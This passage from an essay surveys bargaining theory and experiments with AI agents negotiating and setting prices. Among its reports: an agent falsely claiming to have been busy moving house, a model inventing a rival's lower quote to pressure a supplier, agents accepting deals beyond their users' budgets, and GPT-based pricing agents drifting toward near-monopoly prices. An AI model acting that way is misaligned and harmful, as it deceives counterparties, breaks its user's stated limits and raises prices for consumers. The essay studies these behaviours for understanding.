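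A list price of $50 with no haggling would do almost as well, capturing 75% of the possible gains. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a single well-chosen price captures at least half the possible gains as long as the median buyer values the product more than the median seller does. Even ideal bargaining between one buyer and one seller may therefore add only modestly to the gains from a good list price.

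An outsider could make every good deal happen by paying the two sides, but in this example the subsidy would average $16.67 per negotiation, as much as the deals gain the two sides on average. A platform that wants to make money has an incentive to block some good deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the most profitable broker would let the two sides trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $50 above the seller's. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) found exceptions to the theorem for products that people value more as they get richer, but these depend on how strongly private information affects people's preferences.

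Finding more traders is a better remedy than making faster offers. Ausubel and colleagues describe research on markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers and one price that balances supply and demand. In these markets, the loss from missed trades falls roughly with the square of the number of traders on each side, so ten times as many traders would cut it about a hundredfold. Adding traders works mainly for interchangeable goods.

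### Trying again a second later

If two agents fail to agree and realise they have missed a $20 gain, they could try again immediately. But if they expect a second chance, the buyer's agent will offer less the first time and the seller's agent will ask for more. To capture 84% of the gains in the Chatterjee–Samuelson example, both sides have to walk away from some deals they know are good.

Ausubel and colleagues report that even when two sides can keep making offers, suitable strategies can bring them very close to the best possible result. Other strategies lead to very poor results. In *Durable Goods Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel and Deneckere study a seller whose costs are hidden from buyers. If buyers learned that the costs were low, the seller would soon have to sell at almost no profit, as Coase predicted, so a low-cost seller would rather pretend to have high costs.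 A seller whose costs really are high can show it only by holding out longer than a pretender would.

As offers become more frequent, a seller gains less by admitting to low costs and is more tempted to pretend they are high, so the wait needed to deter pretending gets longer. In the limit, practically nobody trades. Faster offers needn't lead to this result, since Ausubel and Deneckere also construct outcomes with plenty of trade. But faster offers, which help buyers who know the seller's costs, can leave both sides with almost nothing if the costs are private.

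### Deals that need many signatures

Private information causes more trouble when many people have to agree. Suppose a developer would pay $15,000 per home for the consent of all 100 households on a street. The least each household would accept is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20,000, so the average is $10,000 and the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But one household's answer hardly affects whether the project goes ahead, so each can ask for close to $20,000 at little risk. If they all do, their requests total nearly $2 million, which is more than the $1.5 million the developer will pay.

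A procedure that gave every household a reason to be honest would have to pay them about that much anyway. In 1990, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that in situations like this, the chance of agreement falls toward zero as the number of people grows, even if the project is plainly worth its cost. Krier's bargaining club for residents has this problem.

### When only the seller knows the quality

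Private information can also concern the product. Suppose half of all second-hand bicycles of a certain model have a crack that only the owner knows about. A cracked one is worth nothing to its owner and $50 to a buyer who can repair it. A sound one is worth $100 to its owner and $120 to the buyer. Every bicycle is worth more to the buyer than to its owner, so they should all be sold. But the average bicycle is worth only $85 to the buyer, who would lose money on average by offering every owner the $100 that owners of sound bicycles want.

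Raymond Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang modeled a buyer who can raise the offer as fast as they like. Applied to these numbers, their model, as Ausubel and colleagues describe it, predicts that the owners of 60% of the cracked bicycles sell immediately for $25, and then all trade stops. The buyer doesn't offer $100 until the delay has reduced its value to $25 in today's terms. With a shorter wait, more owners of cracked bicycles would hold out for the higher price. If each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1% for everyone, trade stops for 139 days, even if the agents can exchange offers every millisecond.

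A buyer who could make only one offer would do better. They would offer next to nothing, and every owner of a cracked bicycle would accept. No sound bicycles would be sold, but the average gain per bicycle would be $25, compared with $20 when the buyer can make unlimited offers. William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz find that limiting when people can trade can also increase the total gains in similar markets with many buyers. Du and Zhu favour infrequent trading for some assets too, but their reason is that traders hold back their orders, not that sellers hide defects.

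An inspection would help more than either arrangement. If the seller's agent could prove the frame was sound, the buyer could pay between $100 and $120 straight away.

### Waiting as evidence

Waiting is wasteful, but it can also make a negotiator more convincing. Any buyer can claim to be unable to pay more. Going away for two months makes the claim more believable, because a keen buyer would hate to wait that long. Anat Admati and Motty Perry modeled this idea in 1987.

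Suppose the seller would accept $40 for the bicycle, and the buyer values it at either $100 or $60. If the seller knew which, they would settle at about $70 or $50, respectively. A $60 buyer can prove their valuation by waiting, but only if the wait is long enough that a $100 buyer would rather pay $70 now. The $100 buyer gains $30 by paying $70 now or $50 by paying $50 later, so the delay must reduce the value of the later gain to $30 or less. If gains lose 1% of their value each day, this takes about 51 days. The $60 buyer then gets the lower price, but the delay destroys 40% of the $20 surplus.

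Faster messages don't shorten those 51 days, and the wait gets longer if the deal loses value more slowly. If it loses only 10% of its value a year, the buyer must wait about five years. If it loses none, no delay can separate the two kinds of buyer. Employers face the same problem when agents can write job applications for free.

Constant contact can also ruin silence as a signal. Once the buyer has gone silent, the seller can guess that they aren't very keen, and both would gain by agreeing on $50 at once. But if the seller could reach the buyer with that offer, keen buyers would also go silent to get it. Ausubel and colleagues point out that Admati and Perry's result holds only if the buyer can't receive offers during the wait. An agent that is always online can't guarantee this unless a marketplace lets it lock itself out for a chosen period.

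Strikes offer some evidence that waiting conveys information. Ausubel and colleagues describe a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors and its Canadian workers, in which a union leader suggests that a month on strike might show that the company had no more to give, but five days would not. Strikes are also more common when the union is less certain what the company can afford, as this theory predicts. But the evidence on whether longer strikes lead to lower wages is mixed. One American study found that wages fell by 3% for every 100 days on strike, and another found no significant relationship.

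A small charge for each message couldn't replace waiting as a signal, because keen and reluctant buyers would pay the same amount, while a keen buyer loses more from delay. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, argues that bargainers who are unsure whether a deal is worthwhile must communicate some private information before they can agree. If agents can't do this by waiting, they will need another way, such as a certified inspection or a verified budget.

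### Which results favour speed

Coase's result is the clearest case for faster offers, but it applies to a single seller with known costs who can't commit to a price. Even then, daily offers already achieve nearly all of the benefit. Rubinstein's model is close to neutral on speed, since faster offers remove the first proposer's advantage but the more patient side still does better. The obstacles that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for two people, and Mailath and Postlewaite for many, don't depend on the speed of offers.

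The results on hidden costs, hidden quality and waiting count against unlimited speed, because in those situations being able to make another offer immediately can delay or prevent a deal. Theory supports finding many partners more than exchanging offers faster with one, at least when the goods are interchangeable. It also suggests that an agent's ability to prove what it knows and commit to a price should matter more to users than how quickly it replies.

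## Who gains when AI agents bargain with each other

Experiments can show how closely real AI agents match the perfectly rational bargainers of economic theory. Since 2025, researchers have had agents haggle over bicycles, books, wholesale contracts and invented goods. The agents usually found deals worth making, but users with better agents got better prices. The experiments reveal much less about speed, because most varied the model or the information it had, not the pace of negotiation.

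### The same bicycle for $65 and $38

In Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend through their AI agents. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel without telling participants how the runs differed. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs were real.

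Anthropic ran the market four times, so it could compare prices for the same item. An Opus agent sold a folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. An Opus agent selling a lab-grown ruby asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers bid. The Haiku agent selling the same ruby asked for $40 and accepted $35.

The average gap was smaller. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The price is therefore about $5 higher when a strong agent sells to a weak one than when the weak one sells to the strong one, and these items sold for $20 on average. In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku.

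These estimates control for the item but not for the circumstances of each sale. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of the price difference comes from finding those buyers rather than from haggling with them. The distinction hardly matters to a user, but it matters for high-frequency negotiation, because exchanging more offers with one buyer would not reproduce a gain that came from finding a keener one.

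The market was also friendly. One participant asked for an agent that colleagues would see as nice and "not a haggler", and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. Companies negotiating for profit would have more reason to exploit a weaker agent.

Project Deal can't show whether agents got better prices than their users would have, because nobody haggled over the same goods in person. It does show that people valued the service, since 46% said they would pay for an agent like this. Much of that value may come from sales that would not otherwise have happened, as Krier's argument about transaction costs predicts.

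### Why people did not notice a worse agent

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from all four runs before learning which run was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result, a difference that could easily be chance.

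The survey covered only 28 people, so it could have missed a mild preference for Opus and can't establish that users were indifferent. It shows only that the advantage wasn't obvious to them, which is believable because each run gave a person a different set of purchases and sales.

Krier expects competition to keep agents good and loyal because people will leave a bad one. But these participants could compare four sets of results and still didn't reliably prefer the stronger agent's, and a customer of an ordinary service would see only one set. Companies or independent testers could run the same negotiation with several agents and publish the prices, which would help users far more than satisfaction surveys.

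### What agents did not know about their users

Project Swap more clearly separated trading skill from knowledge of the user. Employees in six Anthropic offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books on an open floor to find each person one to read over the summer. The 61% match between the agents' rankings and their users' showed that the agents had learned only a little about people's tastes from a five-minute chat.

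Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. Trading faster would not have given the agents that information.

One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. It had judged the user's taste correctly but didn't know what they owned. Asking the user to approve the purchase would have caught the mistake, but the deal would have had to wait for their answer. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely said that it had been busy moving into a new place. That did no harm, but an agent bargaining over a flat could make a false statement in its user's name that affects the deal.

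### Which instructions make a difference

In Project Deal, telling agents to negotiate aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices. People who wanted aggressive negotiation sold items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Buyers who wanted it paid no less than others. Anthropic also reran Project Swap's trading floors dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did.

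Other experiments found that instructions matter a good deal. In the MIT competition, 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then held 182,812 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the results point to prompt strategy as a central influence and link warm language to better outcomes. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which results depended on who wrote the prompt and how.

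These findings may differ because the instructions differed in quality. Participants in Project Deal described their wishes in a short interview, and "negotiate hard" adds little to what a capable model already does. Entrants in a competition, by contrast, were trying to design a winning negotiator. If so, people who know how to instruct a model, or can pay someone who does, would still have an advantage even if everyone used the same model.

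### Good buyers that are poor sellers

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts and found a less simple ranking of skill than Project Deal did. Project Deal compared only two models from one company, and Opus appeared more skilled than Haiku.

A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer can resell them for $60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The two agents must agree on a quantity and a total payment. If demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which creates a gain of about $2,160 for them to divide. If demand is low, the best order is 40 units and the gain is about $960. A buyer who expects high demand therefore has a reason to claim that it is low, in the hope of paying less.

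Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better in either role. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it kept 65% of the gain and made an average profit of $931. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5-mini kept 48% and made an average of $680. GPT-5.2 did better partly by holding out longer, for about 2.5 rounds rather than 2.

Liang and Xu then paired the leading models of the three companies with each other. All 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. The averages below show how much of the gain each model kept against the other two.

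| Model | Share kept as buyer | Share kept as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got more than GPT-5.2 when buying and much less when selling. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the gain for itself, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to add a margin to its costs and wait for the other side to push. A small business that chose its sales agent from a general ranking of models could lose a lot of money through such a habit.

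Testing a model against itself can also be misleading. Two copies of Gemini-3-Pro divided the gain almost evenly because their aggressive openings offset each other. Against a softer opponent, Gemini-3-Pro won most of the gain with the same opening. All these models have newer successors, so the shares are out of date, but there is still reason to test a model in both roles and against different opponents.

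### Deals that break a user's limits

A user can lose more from an agent that ignores its limits than from one that haggles poorly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models bargain over consumer products. Stronger agents got better deals, as in Project Deal, but some buyers' agents spent more than their budgets, and some negotiations got stuck without a result.

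In the wholesale experiment, agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose money. The leading models never accepted one when they bargained with copies of themselves. The middle group accepted one in 0.6% of negotiations and the oldest group in 19.2%. Most of the failures came from two models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made or received a losing deal in 36% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which ranks equally low but does reason, had a rate of 2.9%.

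In about four-fifths of the losing contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. A seller can check its profit by subtracting the cost of the goods from the payment, but a buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell. Better reasoning would explain why newer models make fewer of these mistakes.

Breaches still occur in newer models. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including several released in 2026, by having pairs of identical agents bargain over the price of a single good. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew its own limit but nothing specific about the other side, in 5.6% when it also knew whether a worthwhile deal existed, and in none when it knew both sides' limits.

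Ordinary software can prevent breaches of this kind by comparing the price with the user's limit before any acceptance becomes binding, and blocking the deal if the price is too high. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for profits. The check takes a fraction of a second, so it would not slow agents down as human approval does. But it works only for limits the user has stated in numbers, and would not have stopped the purchase of a second snowboard.

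### When knowing more leads to worse deals

An agent needs to know its user's limit, but the other side can demand more if it learns that limit. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by running the same markets with three levels of information. At the lowest level, agents knew only what the goods were worth to their own users. At the middle level, they also received a ranking, such as which good the other side preferred. At the highest level, they knew the exact values.

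In one test, two agents traded quantities of two goods. Suppose one user has oranges and the other has lemons. Each orange is worth $1 to its owner and $4 to the lemon owner, while each lemon is worth $1 to its owner and $2 to the orange owner. If they swap two oranges for two lemons, the orange owner gains $2 and the lemon owner gains $6, a total of $8. If the orange owner's agent knows these exact values, it can see that the other side would still accept one orange for two lemons. The orange owner would then gain $3 and the lemon owner only $2. The total falls to $5 because one orange stays with the user who values it less.

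Several strong models captured less of the possible gains when agents knew each other's exact values than when they knew only each other's rankings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. In markets that gave the second agent more room to exploit the first, the second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points and the first agent's fell by more than 22. With exact values, the weaker GPT-6 Luna improved from 68.9% to 79.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. These two models had been missing good trades, and the extra information helped them find enough of those trades to outweigh what they lost to tougher demands.

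The losses were larger in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded only if the bid at least matched the asking price.

Suppose the second buyer would pay up to $70 and the second seller would accept as little as $45. If they know only how they rank in the market, the buyer might bid $60 and the seller might ask for $55, so they trade. If they know each other's limits, each may try to take most of the $25 gain. The buyer may then bid $50 while the seller asks for $65, so they don't trade and neither gains anything.

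With exact values instead of rankings, the share of possible gains captured fell from 94.6% to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, and from 98.9% to 91.0% for GPT-5.1. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the auction still paired buyers and sellers who could together have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, but many of them named prices too far apart to trade. When the researchers mixed four models from different companies, all six combinations also did worse with exact values.

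These agents had only one chance to agree on a price, whereas in ordinary haggling a buyer who bids $50 and a seller who asks for $65 can see the gap and try again. The auctions therefore probably overstate how much two agents that can keep talking would lose through such greed. But the auctions do show a danger in collecting a single sealed bid from each agent, as a batch auction might.

When agents traded ten goods instead of two, giving them exact values rather than rankings improved results for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for the other. GPT-5.1 achieved 63.8% of the possible gains with rankings and 80.4% with exact values. Exact values helped because the agents had far more packages to search, and a ranking was less useful for choosing among them.

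Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator that looked for the deal with the largest total gain that both agents would accept. Its agreements were nearly the best possible. But a mediator in a real market would have to get those values from users, who might do better by exaggerating, the obstacle Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

### More messages per deal

Erdogan and colleagues came closest to testing one kind of speed when they varied the number of messages agents could send. In bargaining over a single price, they allowed two, four or six messages. The last message could only accept or reject an offer, so with two messages, one side made an offer and the other could not make a counteroffer.

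When the agents had only two messages and both price limits were known, whoever went first had a large advantage. GPT-5.1 as seller kept 97.3% of the gain when it made the only offer and 0.4% when it had to respond. If the seller would accept no less than $40 for a bicycle and the buyer would pay no more than $100, the price would be about $98 in the first case and just over $40 in the second. With six messages, the seller kept 74.5% when it went first and 32.6% when it went second, so the bicycle would sell for about $85 or $60.

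Other models' deals became even more balanced. Scores ranged from 0, where one side took everything, to 1 for an equal split. With full information, GPT-6 Sol's completed deals averaged 0.06 (equivalent to a split of about 98 to 2) when it had two messages and 0.83 (about 71 to 29) when it had six. Claude Opus 5.5's average rose from 0.24 to 0.92.

A perfectly rational agent would not have shared more. In the six-message version, the side that went first also made the last offer, which the other side had to accept or get nothing, so the first side could wait and demand almost everything at the end. The extra messages therefore produced fairer deals because these agents were willing to compromise, and a model trained to bargain harder might not be.

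As the seller, Grok 4.7 kept 98.7% of the gain in six-message negotiations when it went first. When GPT-5.1 knew both sides' limits, it reached the last possible offer in 57% of six-message negotiations, and in three-quarters of those final offers it demanded more than in its previous one. When it knew only whether a deal was possible, it reached the last offer in 17% of negotiations. The fixed message limit made it attractive to wait for the final offer and then demand more. Agents that could always send another message would lose that advantage, though they might also have less reason to agree.

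Extra messages can increase the total gain when agents negotiate over more than price. Erdogan and colleagues extended the exchange of goods from two messages to twelve. GPT-5.1's results improved by 30.6 percentage points when each agent knew only its own valuations of the goods, but by 2.8 points when it also knew the other's. The extra messages therefore made up for information the agents lacked at the start.

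This is good support for the view that more offers let agents find better packages. But two people could exchange twelve messages in an afternoon, so the results don't show whether the next three hundred would help. The small improvement among well-informed agents suggests that more offers stop helping once each side understands what the other wants.

### What extra rounds cost

The wholesale experiment let AI agents bargain for up to ten rounds and compared them with a theoretical benchmark of two perfectly rational sides. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average to reach agreement, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. They still agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible gain, not counting any losses from delay.

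Better models negotiated for more rounds. The leading group averaged 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9% of the gain, while the oldest group averaged 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. In Liang and Xu's interpretation, strong agents keep proposing, rejecting and adjusting until they find good terms, while weaker ones settle on an early guess.

In most of the experiment, the instructions also made profits worth less with each additional round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit agreed in the third round was worth 81% of the same profit in the first. After this discount, the agents captured 66% of the possible gain, because the extra rounds offset much of the benefit of better terms. GPT-5.2, the quickest of the leading models, captured 77%, while Qwen3-Max, the slowest, captured 51%.

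That loss depends on how long a round takes in real life. If the contract loses a tenth of its value every day and each offer waits a day for someone to approve it, three rounds lose a substantial part of that value. At two seconds per offer, the same search loses almost none, and users keep close to the full 95%. Quick replies therefore help agents that need several tries to find good terms. This is an inference from the results, since Liang and Xu never changed the actual time between offers.

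In one set of negotiations, they tested the effect of removing the penalty for delay by dropping the discount factor from both the instructions and the payoffs. The average number of rounds rose from 3.39 to 4.02, with no significant change in the gains agents captured. That fits the small improvement Erdogan and colleagues found when already well-informed agents were allowed more messages.

More reasoning may replace some rounds of negotiation. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason more, it reached agreement in fewer rounds and on equally good terms. Letting agents exchange only numerical offers would shorten messages, but it slightly reduced the agreement rate, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of gains captured, from 95.4% to 92.8%.

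### Pretending to be patient

The AI agents divided the gain roughly in the direction Rubinstein's theory predicts, with more going to the more patient side, but their splits were closer to even. When the seller was much more patient, AI buyers got 40% of the gain, compared with 13% in the theoretical benchmark. When the buyer was much more patient, AI buyers got 71%, compared with 91% in the benchmark.

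The factors Liang and Xu examined explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares of the gain. They attribute 90% of that explained portion to patience, which is about 14% of all the variation. Most of the variation came from other sources, including differences between companies' models and randomness in their replies.

A user can also have an AI agent bargain as if the user were more patient than they are. For example, a firm that needs parts urgently can tell its agent to act as though it has plenty of time. In one comparison, a deal lost 30% of its value to the seller with each round of delay (a discount factor of 0.7). Seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when their instructions gave the discount factor as 0.9 instead.

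The other agent had been told that the same 0.9 figure was true, so it had no reason to suspect a bluff. In a real market, every seller's agent could claim to be patient, and buyers would soon learn to ignore the claim. Pretending to be patient can also backfire on the user, who still bears the real loss from each round while the agent holds out. The advantage in the experiment is probably close to the most such a bluff could gain.

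### The first offer or the best one

When several sellers compete for one customer, a quick reply can matter more than a good offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which customers' agents look for businesses, ask for proposals and choose one. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, and replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The agents also did much worse as the market grew, so access to more businesses didn't reliably lead to a better choice.

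Suppose one plumber's agent offers to do a job for $200 and replies in one second, while another's offers $150 for the same job and replies in three. A customer's agent that takes the first acceptable proposal pays $50 more to save two seconds. Sellers would have good reason to spend money on faster replies and little reason to cut their prices. This resembles the race for speed on stock exchanges, except that the customer's own agent creates it rather than the exchange's rules.

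It is unclear whether models released in 2026 still accept early proposals instead of waiting for better ones. The newer models that Erdogan and colleagues tested either had one partner or took part in auctions where everyone bid at once, so they never had to choose between an early proposal and a better late one. Liang and Xu's agents also had one partner. In their experiment, it hardly mattered who made the first offer. Buyers got 54.1% of the gain when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. The stronger models negotiated for more rounds, which suggests that they are less willing to accept an early offer, but a model that rejects a seller's first price may still not wait to hear from other sellers.

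In Project Deal, an Opus agent sold the ruby above its asking price because several buyers wanted it. That is encouraging, but the agent was selling, and a single sale can't show that agents no longer favor early proposals. A direct test would send a customer's agent the same proposals in a different order and with different delays, and see whether its choice changed. Until a model passes such a test, its users would be better off having it collect proposals for a fixed time and compare them only at the end. For someone hiring a plumber, even a ten-minute wait would rarely matter.

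## Whether fast agents would raise prices together

Comparing proposals helps a buyer only if the sellers are competing. If three plumbers' agents all find that undercutting each other lowers their profits, a buyer's agent can wait ten minutes and still have only three inflated quotes to choose from. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Competition law is mostly aimed at cartels, in which sellers do agree.

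### When a price cut stops paying

Suppose the two shops that sell the same kettle for $50 each pay $30 for it. Each shop sells 50 a week and earns $1,000. If one cuts its price to $49, it gets all the customers, sells 100 kettles and earns $1,900 that week. If the other shop then drops its price to $30 and keeps it there, neither earns anything afterwards. The first shop's cut earns it an extra $900 once and costs it $1,000 every week after that.

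The same reasoning works for any number of equal sellers. If *n* sellers share a monopoly profit of *M* per round, each earns *M*/*n* per round for as long as they all hold the price. With a discount factor of δ, that stream is worth (*M*/*n*) / (1 − δ). A seller who undercuts slightly gets nearly *M* once and then nothing. Holding the price is therefore worthwhile if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, and ten need at least 0.9. At an interest rate of 10% a year, two sellers meet their threshold even if they change prices only once every six years. Larger groups can meet theirs by changing prices more often.

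| Time between price changes | Most sellers who could hold the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| One year | 11 |
| One month | about 125 |
| One week | about 550 |
| One hour | about 92,000 |

Few markets have 550 sellers of the same product. By this measure, most shops were patient enough to collude long before they had software, so impatience is rarely the reason they don't.

Faster repricing makes the threat of a price war cheaper to carry out, so sellers are more likely to believe it. If five kettle shops reprice weekly, a shop that undercuts the others gains about $1,500, and the others would have to give up all profit for nearly four weeks to wipe out that gain. If they reprice hourly, the gain is about $9, and a price war of less than four hours is enough.

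But the formula shows only that a high price could last. The same five shops could also settle at $35 or $42. To keep the price at $50 without talking, they all have to arrive at it and then notice when one of them charges something else.

### Discounts that rivals cannot see

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret discounts undermine collusion. A seller can keep its list price at $50, quietly charge a large customer $45, and hope its rivals blame the lost sale on bad luck.

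In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers charged after individual discounts, hoping to help buyers. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that prices instead rose 15–20% within a year, far more than inflation. The most likely reason is that the makers could now see each other's discounts.

When sellers can't see discounts directly, reacting faster may not help them. Suppose two sellers know only the average price customers pay, which also varies by chance. Chance typically moves the daily average by 20 cents, and a secret discount lowers it by 10 cents. Over a month, the chance movements mostly cancel out and the discount is easy to detect. Over a single hour, chance moves the average by about $1. If the sellers started a price war whenever an hour's average fell by $1, chance alone would start one in 15% of hours, and a real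 discount would raise that only to 18%.

Judging a whole month at a time doesn't solve this if sellers can watch the average as it develops, because a seller could wait until luck has pushed the average up and then discount without being noticed. Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that, under conditions like these, collusion becomes impossible as the time between moves shrinks. In their model, two firms continuously receive noisy information that doesn't reveal which of them cheated. Clear evidence, such as a copy of a rival's offer, would change the result.

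Quick replies therefore help sellers keep prices high when everyone can see them, but may have the opposite effect when prices are hidden. An experiment with language models supports the claim that visibility matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. Prices settled 22% above the competitive level when both agents had equal access to past prices, and 7% above it when one agent had less access to its rival's past prices.

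High-frequency negotiation should produce thousands of private prices, which makes tacit collusion harder than it is among online shops with list prices. However, agents also make it easier to spy on rivals, because a seller's agent could pose as a customer and ask them for quotes all day.

Buyers' agents might also reveal discounts by telling one seller what another has offered. Such reports are poor evidence now because agents make them up. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a business simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 invented a lower quote from another distributor to put pressure on a supplier. If agents could prove that a quote was real, perhaps with tools like those ARIA is funding, honest buyers would get better deals in the short term. But sellers would also learn who was undercutting them, as the Danish concrete makers did.

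### Petrol stations and allergy tablets

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often, in smaller steps and with quicker responses to rivals. Stations may adopt software for reasons that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

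In places with two competing stations, margins didn't rise when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28%, according to a 2020 version of the study, and the increase took about a year to appear. Stations without local competitors had no such increase, so it's unlikely that the software was simply better at setting prices. The 28% applies to the station's margin, not the whole pump price. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, it would be just over 2 cents.

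This is fairly strong evidence that software can weaken competition, though the researchers had to infer who was using it. Petrol is also close to ideal for tacit collusion because the product is nearly identical everywhere, each station has few neighbours, and everyone can see every price. None of these conditions holds when an agent negotiates the price of a kitchen table in private.

Prices can also rise without threats or any attempt to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Some repriced hourly, one daily and the others weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged roughly 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly ones roughly 30% more.

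The fast seller can be cheaper while everyone pays more. For example, two firms sell similar software, and extra copies cost them nothing. Each sells 100 copies a week, minus five for every dollar of its own price, plus four for every dollar of its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each does best by charging $16.67.

If one firm sets its price on Monday and the other can respond at any time, the slow firm knows that the fast one would follow a price cut, and would respond to an increase by raising its own price by less. The slow firm therefore charges $20.59 and the fast one $18.24. Weekly profits rise from $1,389 to $1,441 for the slow firm and to $1,663 for the fast one. Customers pay more at both firms, even though each is only maximizing its own profit.

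Using a model fitted to the retailers, Brown and MacKay estimate that average prices rise by about 5%. That figure depends on the model, since nobody observed the same shops with equal speeds. Here too, a rule about timing may do more than a limit on speed, because the effect comes from some sellers replying faster than others. Making them all set prices at the same moment would remove it, but slowing them all equally wouldn't.

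### Programs that learn by trial and error

Much of the worry about pricing software began with an experiment that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published in 2020. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices, records how much each one earned and gradually favours the best. Two programs with no instructions to cooperate learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and over several rounds both returned to the high price. This looked like the punishment that the theory of collusion describes.

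These programs take hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, and its random experiments would lose money in the meantime. A program that repriced every second would need less than six days. But the program learns from sales, so a shop that sells 100 kettles a week would get almost no information from changing its price every second.

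Another criticism is that some of the programs may have failed to compete by mistake. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites studies showing that similarly high prices can result when programs stop experimenting before they discover that a price cut would increase their profit. The outcome also depends on whether programs calculate what other prices would have earned. Customers pay the same whether sellers fail to undercut each other by mistake or punish those who do, but the remedy differs. A competitor could take business from sellers who are bad at undercutting, whereas sellers who punish price cuts would retaliate.

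Many other learning programs end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven kinds in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. One method often kept prices high, but among the rest, 20 of the 21 pairings ended near the competitive price. Programs that used a rival's visible price to calculate what every other price would have earned reached that level within 10,000 rounds, while those that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000.

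### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training, because they already have a general understanding of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running GPT-4 set prices for similar products over 300 rounds. After each round, the agents saw both prices and their own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, and they could not message each other.

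With prices scaled so that each product costs $10 to make, the competitive price was $14.70 and the monopoly price was $19.20. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they repeated that the agent should protect profit. In the second, they encouraged aggressive experiments and added that a lower price usually sells more units. Most shop owners would see little difference between the two sets. Agents given the second set charged $16.89 on average, while those given the first charged considerably more and earned combined profits close to a monopolist's.

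A rerun in February 2026 with a much newer model, GPT-5.2, also produced high prices. With the first set of instructions, the average price was $17.90, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The extra profit was about 43% of what a monopolist would have gained.

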